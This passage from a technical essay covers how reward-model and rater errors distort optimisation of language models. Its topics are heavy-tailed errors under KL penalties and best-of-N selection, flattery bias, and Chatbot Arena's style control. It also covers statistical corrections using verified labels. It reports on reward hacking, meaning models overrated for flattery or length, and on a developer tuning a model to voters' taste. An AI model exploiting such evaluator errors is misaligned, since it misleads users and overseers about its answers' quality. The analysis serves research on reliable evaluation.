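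The newest measurements concern the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 labels and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy they recorded the best average gold score at any N. With M labels, this peak grew in a straight line with √log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They also proved an upper limit on the gain,

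σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the allowed divergence from the original model and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Going from a thousand labels to a million raises the limit set by the data by about 40 percent if p = 1 and by about 80 percent if p = 0.01. The bound also implies that the allowed divergence should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. The trend persisted when Aouad and colleagues added random choice to the labels, which changed 33.6 percent of them.

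In both gold-model experiments, the gold model supplied the labels and also scored the results, so whatever it scored highly counted as good. The curves therefore reflect limited data, random noise and the proxies' own weaknesses, and more labels raise the peak. The curves leave out any error that the gold model would share with human raters.

With real reward models and moderate N, declines seem uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions all involved programming, and in the worst, selection lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure based only on the top scores at predicting where a limit on N would help.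 These results are reassuring about correctness at N = 32, but the tests didn't cover flattery or much larger N.

### Error tails and the penalty

Whether a penalty on departure from the original model is enough depends partly on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

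Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a model that behaves like the original except that, with probability 1/t, it gives a response that the reward model overrates by more than t. This raises the average reward by about 1, however large t is. The cost in divergence is roughly

(1/t) × log((1/t) / P(error > t))

For t = 1,000, the penalty is about 500 if the errors are normal and about 1 if their tail is exponential. If the tail falls as 1/t², the penalty is 0.007, and it approaches zero as t grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore reach any reward with almost no penalty while being no better than the original. The theorem shows that such models exist, though training may not produce them.

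Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for best-of-N selection by considering what can be inferred from a very high score. Suppose half of the responses are good, with a true value of 1, and the rest have a true value of 0. The table gives the probability that a response is good for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors (exponential tails) | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) |
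|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

When errors have heavy tails, an extreme score almost certainly comes from an extreme error. The score then carries little information about quality, and selecting for it is no better than choosing at random. Redescending estimators give no weight to very distant readings for the same reason.

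Light tails are not enough, however. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit if the true value has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and *independent* of it. In the best-of-N example, flattery is normally distributed, but the true value falls when bc exceeds 1. The theorem doesn't apply there because the responses that the reward model overrates most are also the most harmful. Gui and colleagues give another exception, in which the worst responses have the most variable scores. Selecting the highest-scoring response can then be worse than choosing at random, even if the errors are normally distributed.

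Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two public reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. They expect the errors to depend on true value. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) made proxy rewards artificially heavy-tailed. The gold score rose and then collapsed under the usual penalty, but it typically rose and levelled off under penalties based on other measures of divergence.

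In the flattery example, training with a penalty of strength β raises average quality by 1/β and average flattery by b/β, so the true value changes by (1 − bc)/β. If bc exceeds 1, a stronger penalty reduces the damage, but no value of β produces a gain. If the harm is instead 0.3s² and b = 1, the true value changes by 1/β − 0.3/β². This gain peaks at 0.83 when β = 0.6 and falls to zero at β = 0.3. Limiting optimization is valuable here, but choosing the limit requires some knowledge of the harm.

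Other limits act on the selection itself. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested choosing at random among 75 candidate robot actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The benefit was modest, and no single weighting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses that look atypical, and reports that results then keep improving as N grows. This should help against strange responses that a reward model overrates by accident. It is less likely to help against flattery, because flattering answers are common in the data and look typical.

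## What can reveal or correct a shared error?

Putting a certified 20 kg weight on the scale reveals its error. If the scale shows 22 kg, it reads 2 kg heavy, and subtracting 2 kg from the median of 72 kg gives the crate's true weight, 70 kg. The certified weight helps where extra weighings don't because whoever certified it used a different instrument.

The correction also assumes that the scale is off by the same number of kilograms at 20 kg as at 70 kg. If the scale reads 3 percent too high, the certified 20 kg weight shows 20.6 kg and the 70 kg crate shows 72.1 kg. Subtracting 0.6 kg from the crate's reading gives 71.5 kg, so 1.5 kg of the 2.1 kg error remains.

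Correcting preference labels likewise requires some information unaffected by the raters' shared error, and an assumption about how that information applies to the rest of the labels.

### Labels that somebody has checked

*Verified labels* are a small set of labels checked by a method that doesn't share the main data's error, such as looking up the facts or running the code. Charikar and colleagues use the term *semi-verified learning* for learning that combines such labels with a large untrusted data set. The learner uses the untrusted data to narrow the answer down to a few candidates, as in list-decodable learning, and the verified labels to choose between them. In the example of the hundred raters, where the candidates are 5 and 7, someone can carefully work out the right scores for a few answers to see which group to believe.

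A few checks against trusted data can be enough to reveal or correct a shared error. *A Data Prism* (2017) considers a crowd of workers who each answer a few randomly chosen questions from a long yes-or-no list. Only a fraction α of the workers are reliable, and the rest may be biased in any way or malicious. The number of verified answers needed depends on α and on the error the analyst will accept, but not on the length of the list. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) uses a clean reference set when the data comes from several sources. In its experiments, a relatively small reference set was enough even when more than half of the data was corrupted or uninformative.

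Both methods need some workers or sources that are right. If every rater has the habit, the verified labels are the only way to measure it.

That takes more of them. Suppose raters favour confident answers, and a developer wants to know whether confident answers really are better. The developer draws a random sample of pairs, each with one confident and one hesitant answer, and checkers establish which is better. If tone has nothing to do with quality, the confident answer will be better in about half of the pairs. To detect a true share p that differs from one half, the developer needs

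n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

pairs. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real departure. For a 5-point departure, p = 0.55 and n is about 780. A 10-point departure takes only about 190 pairs, but a 1-point departure takes nearly 20,000.

When graduate students fact-checked chatbot answers for *Chatbot Arena* (2024), each comparison took them 3 to 5 minutes. At that speed, 780 comparisons take 39 to 65 hours, a manageable amount of work for any company that trains chatbots. But the result is an average over the topics in the sample, and a developer who wants a separate result for each of ten topics needs 7,800 comparisons.

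### A few checked labels and many cheap ones

*Prediction-powered inference* lets the cheap labels do some of the work. Let z be the verified label of a pair and g the cheap one, each 1 if it favours the confident answer and 0 if not. The estimate of the true share is

λ × (average of g over the unchecked pairs) + average of (z − λg) over the checked pairs

With λ = 1, the first part is the crowd's preference rate on the unchecked pairs, and the second corrects for the crowd's average error, measured on the checked pairs. Suppose the crowd prefers the confident answer in 62 percent of 20,000 unchecked pairs. In 500 checked pairs, the crowd prefers it 61 percent of the time and the checkers 46 percent. The estimate is 62 + (46 − 61) = 47 percent. The crowd's bias enters both parts with opposite signs, so it cancels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the bias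 cancels for any fixed λ, however biased the cheap labels are.

Cheap labels save much of the checking only when they correlate strongly with the verified labels. With the best λ and plenty of cheap labels, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what the verified labels alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between z and g. If both kinds of label split about evenly and agree on 77 percent of pairs, ρ is 0.54 and the 780 comparisons fall to about 550, or to about 280 at 90 percent agreement. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies, which reduce to the classical ones when the cheap labels carry no information.

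With very few verified labels, the combination can do worse than those labels alone, because the analyst has to estimate the best λ from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues proved in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that, for normal data, the combination beats the n verified labels alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). This minimum is 0.33 for 11 labels and 0.10 for 102.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested a method that learns from the checked pairs how to predict z from g, fills in z everywhere else and treats the predictions as real labels. The resulting confidence intervals failed to cover the truth at the stated rate in realistic conditions.

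The worst failure is a badly chosen sample. If the checkers choose only pairs whose facts are easy to look up, they measure the crowd's error on those pairs, and the formula then applies that measurement to the hard ones.

Verified labels may be too expensive to collect. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explores using several imperfect measurements of the same thing instead. Whether that works depends on how the measurements' errors are related, as an older method makes clear. Code each judge's verdict and the truth as +1 or −1, and let a_i be the average product of judge i's verdict and the truth, so that a judge who is right 80 percent of the time has a = 0.6. If the judges' errors are independent, the average product m_ij of two judges' verdicts equals a_i × a_j. With three judges,

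a_1 = √(m_12 × m_13 / m_23)

and nobody needs to know the truth. Three independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time have m = 0.36 for every pair, and the formula correctly returns 0.6. Now let judges 1 and 2 share a habit that raises m_12 to 0.66 without changing how often either is right. The formula rates both of them 91 percent accurate and the independent third judge 72 percent.

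Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* that such unnoticed dependence leaves a bias that more unlabelled data doesn't remove. Their remedy is to compute a_1 from many trios and take the median, which works if the trios with a shared error are a small enough minority. In a test on real data, the uncorrected method had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 64.8, the median version 68.1, and the same amount of labelled data 71.8. The median version therefore recovered about half of the difference between the uncorrected method and labelled data.

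### Screening and style control at Chatbot Arena

Another approach is to include the suspected bias in the model. Chatbot Arena, the voting site introduced earlier (later known as LMArena, and as Arena since early 2026), has both screened out odd voters and adjusted for a taste that ordinary voters share.

The site's 2024 test for odd voters compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models and calculates how surprising it is. It adds up these scores for each user and flags the user if the total is too high at any of five random moments. The researchers tried it on 25 normal users and 25 clearly abnormal ones, some of whom had typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 abnormal users and one normal user. In July 2025 the site strengthened two other filters. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), one removes excess copies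 of very common prompts, which discards about 10 percent of votes. The other covers conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, which account for under 4 percent of votes.

All of this protects against contamination. A voter who likes long answers as much as everybody else does will never look surprising.

*Shared taste.* The remedy for that came in August 2024, with LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Ordinarily the site fits a Bradley-Terry model with one score β per language model. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

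P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · (z_A,B))

Here z_A,B contains the standardised relative differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ contains their weights. The regression estimates β and γ together, but the ranking uses only β. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. With this weight for length, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56 percent of the time against an equal opponent. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control has been the site's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

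*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does something similar for a ranking in which an AI judge compares models. It predicts the judge's choices from the instruction, the model and the difference in response length, then uses the predictions to calculate a length-controlled win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. The increase shows that the AI judge had overvalued length compared with Chatbot Arena's human voters, but not whether the voters value length correctly, because their votes are the standard here.

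A regression can adjust only for features that somebody thought to measure. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and after the change, models with a lively style, such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, fell in the ranking. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". So at least one developer had tuned a model to the voters' taste before the site began to adjust for tone.

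More seriously, style and quality are correlated. A complete answer tends to be longer, so the estimate of γ includes any effect that length and quality share. LMSYS acknowledged this. Votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, give an idea of how much it matters. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes and found that adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. On the arena's live ranking, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

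Adjusting the ranking did not improve its agreement with tests that have correct answers, although it should have if the adjustment removed only bias. Over 38 models, the correlation with an index of such tests was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be due to chance, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models. Still, these results don't show that the adjusted ranking is the better guide to ability.

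Other recent criticism concerns errors that style control was never meant to fix. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objected to pre-release testing that gave some companies more data than others, to uneven sampling, and to the removal of models without notice. How much these practices matter is disputed. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that dishonest votes making up less than 2 percent of the total can move some models up two or three places. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful but are only a weak check on whether those answers are true.

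| What the site did | Error it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged unusual voters | Pranks, bots and careless votes | Any taste that most voters share |
| Removed repeated prompts and attempts to identify the models | Overcounted prompts, voters who know which model is which | The same tastes |
| Adjusted for length, formatting and tone | A shared taste for those features | Tastes nobody measured, and it may remove some quality |
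| Had experts check a sample of votes | Factual mistakes that voters overlook | Mistakes that the experts share |

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists two rankings added in July 2026. One ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers, which adds information that the votes don't contain. The other uses reward models built from millions of the site's own votes, so it can be expected to repeat whatever the voters have in common.

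### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

An experiment can separate style from quality where a regression can't. The experimenter rewrites an answer in a more confident tone, keeping the content the same, and asks raters to choose between the two versions. Both are equally correct, so tone causes any departure from an even split. The sample-size formula also applies to this experiment. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment of this kind can settle what their votes mean, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

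The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues with rewritten answers, described earlier, comes closest to such a trial, and people showed no general preference for the sycophantic versions. But a test with 100 independent comparisons has an 80 percent chance of detecting a departure from an even split only if the departure is about 14 points or more. Even though three people judged each pair, which helps somewhat, the experiment could easily have missed a bias of 5 points.

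Rewriting also changes more than it should. Doubling an answer's length without adding content means padding it, and raters who dislike padding may still overvalue length in answers that are naturally long.

Later ratings can also add information that the original labels lack. Someone who follows an AI's advice on a tax form can rate it again when the tax office replies. This requires that the outcome becomes known and that the person connects it with the advice. Suppose 62 percent of raters at first prefer a flattering answer that is 0.5 points worse, but only 38 percent do once they know the outcome. If half of the raters learn the outcome, the later ratings split 50 to 50. More than half must learn it before most ratings favor the better answer. The lower ratings in the earlier study of disempowering conversations, where users often showed regret, suggest that some people do learn the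 outcome.

### Two chances to be right about the raters

*Doubly robust* methods have a promising name. They combine two models and give the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. In preference learning, the task might be to estimate how often raters would approve of a new language model's answers, using labels collected on an old one. The estimate is

average of g(new answers) + average of w × (z − g(old answers))

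where g predicts approval, z is the actual label, and w is how much more often the new model gives that answer than the old one did.

Suppose raters approve of 62 percent of flattering answers and 38 percent of plain ones. The old model flatters in 20 percent of its answers and the new one in 60 percent, so raters would approve of 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 38 = 52.4 percent of the new model's answers. Suppose also that g predicts 50 percent for every answer, so the first part of the formula is 50. In the second part, flattering answers make up 20 percent of the old data, have a weight of 3 and get approval 12 points above the prediction, which adds 7.2. Plain answers make up 80 percent, have a weight of 0.5 and get approval 12 points below the prediction, which subtracts 4.8. The total is 52.4. If g is right and the weights are wrong, the differences z − g average to zero and the total is again 52.4.

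But 52.4 is only what the raters would say. If flattering answers are actually good 38 percent of the time and plain ones 62 percent, the figure the developer wants is 47.6, and neither of the two models contains it. The double protection covers mistakes in modelling the labels, so it doesn't help when the labels themselves are wrong.

The same formula corrects a shared error when z is a verified label. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* describes a method in which experts code some of the documents and the analyst uses their labels to correct predictions for the whole collection. The weights are unusually trustworthy in this case because the researchers often choose which documents the experts see.

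### Reporting a range

When nobody can measure the bias, an analyst can still report how the conclusion depends on it. In the running example, the flattering answer leads by 0.50 points in the labels. If raters add b points for its flattery, its true lead is 0.50 − b, so it is better only if b is below 0.50.

Such a statement becomes useful with outside evidence about b. In two of the human data sets, agreeable answers got a bonus of about 0.36 points. If all of that was bias and b can't be larger, the lead is between 0.14 and 0.50, and the ranking doesn't change. If b might be as large as 1, the lead could be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.50. An experiment can then narrow the range. For example, if raters chose the flattering version in 73 percent of 780 rewritten pairs, b would be between about 0.84 and 1.16. The lead would then be between −0.66 and −0.34, which would make the flattering answer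 the worse one.

Zilinskas and colleagues similarly recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The 80 models that moved fewer than ten places have reasonably stable positions. The votes are not enough to determine how good a model is when it ranks 47th on one list and 1st on the other.

The analyst chooses the range, and a range that is too narrow gives false confidence. The true bias may also involve a feature that the analysis leaves out.

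### Why more reward models don't help

Developers sometimes train several reward models and average their scores, or use the lowest score to be cautious. This looks like asking several judges. If model k gives a response the score q + bs + e_k, where q is quality and s is flattery, averaging K models leaves

q + bs + (average of the e_k)

Averaging five models whose errors e_k are independent with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks the random part to 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks only to 0.77. The shared error b doesn't shrink in either case, because every model learned it from the same labels. Taking the lowest of the five scores doesn't help. When the errors are independent, it lowers every response's score by about 1.16 points on average, so the gap between a flattering response and a plain one doesn't change. This method penalises responses on which the models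 disagree, so it can't correct a preference for flattery that they all share.

Tests of real reward models suggest that they share errors. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined scored the list-formatted version higher in nearly 90 percent of the artificial pairs described earlier. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models systematically score the answers of certain language models higher than those models' standing with human voters justifies, and found signs of the same pattern in a ranking by AI judges. Reward models that start from the same network may also share an error even if their labels differ, since a network that Wu trained on labels chosen by coin flip still favoured long responses in its rankings.

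*CHARM* recalibrates reward models to match Chatbot Arena's scores, which come from human votes. These scores are an independent check on errors that the reward models make and people don't, but not on a taste that the voters share with the models.

### What if the checkers have the same bias?

It is reasonable to doubt that either experts or AI judges are independent of other human raters, because experts are people too and AI judges learned from people's writing and often from their ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges favoured sycophantic answers more than humans did. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with Chatbot Arena's voters. All seven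 differed significantly from the voters in how they treated length, bold text and sentiment, at least before a correction for the number of tests. As with the vaccine surveys, such differences show that at least one group is wrong, but not which one.

Two experts using a search engine re-judged samples of 160 votes from Chatbot Arena, as did GPT-4, the site's AI judge. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-4-Turbo won against two weaker models.

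| Who judged | Wins against Llama-2-13b | Wins against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| First expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Second expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 79.4% |

The experts favoured the stronger model more than the voters did, and the researchers attributed the disagreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Win rates alone can't establish whether those mistakes were random, but randomly flipping about 9 percent of votes in the comparisons with Llama-2-13b and 13 percent in those with GPT-3.5-Turbo would produce the same gaps. GPT-4 favoured the stronger model less than either expert did in each comparison, so replacing the voters with it would have closed little or none of the gap.

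Looking things up seems to have helped the experts. A graduate student who only reads two answers and picks one may be as easily impressed by a confident tone as anybody else. A program that fails its tests still fails when its author explains it well, and whoever writes a question with a false premise knows in advance that any answer accepting the premise is wrong. Arena put such questions to more than 80 language models. The share of answers that clearly objected to the premise ranged from 2 to 91 percent, so a model from the bottom of that range would be no use as a judge for checking facts.

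These methods stop working when there is no answer to look up. Even the two fact-checking experts agreed with each other on only 79 to 90 percent of the votes, mainly because some prompts have no correct answer.

A checker who is only partly independent can still help. Suppose a flattering answer is truly 0.50 points worse than another, but ordinary raters add 1 point for flattery and experts add 0.3. The ordinary raters' labels put the flattering answer ahead by 0.50. Correcting the labels to match the experts puts it behind by 0.20, which is still too small a gap but ranks the better answer first.
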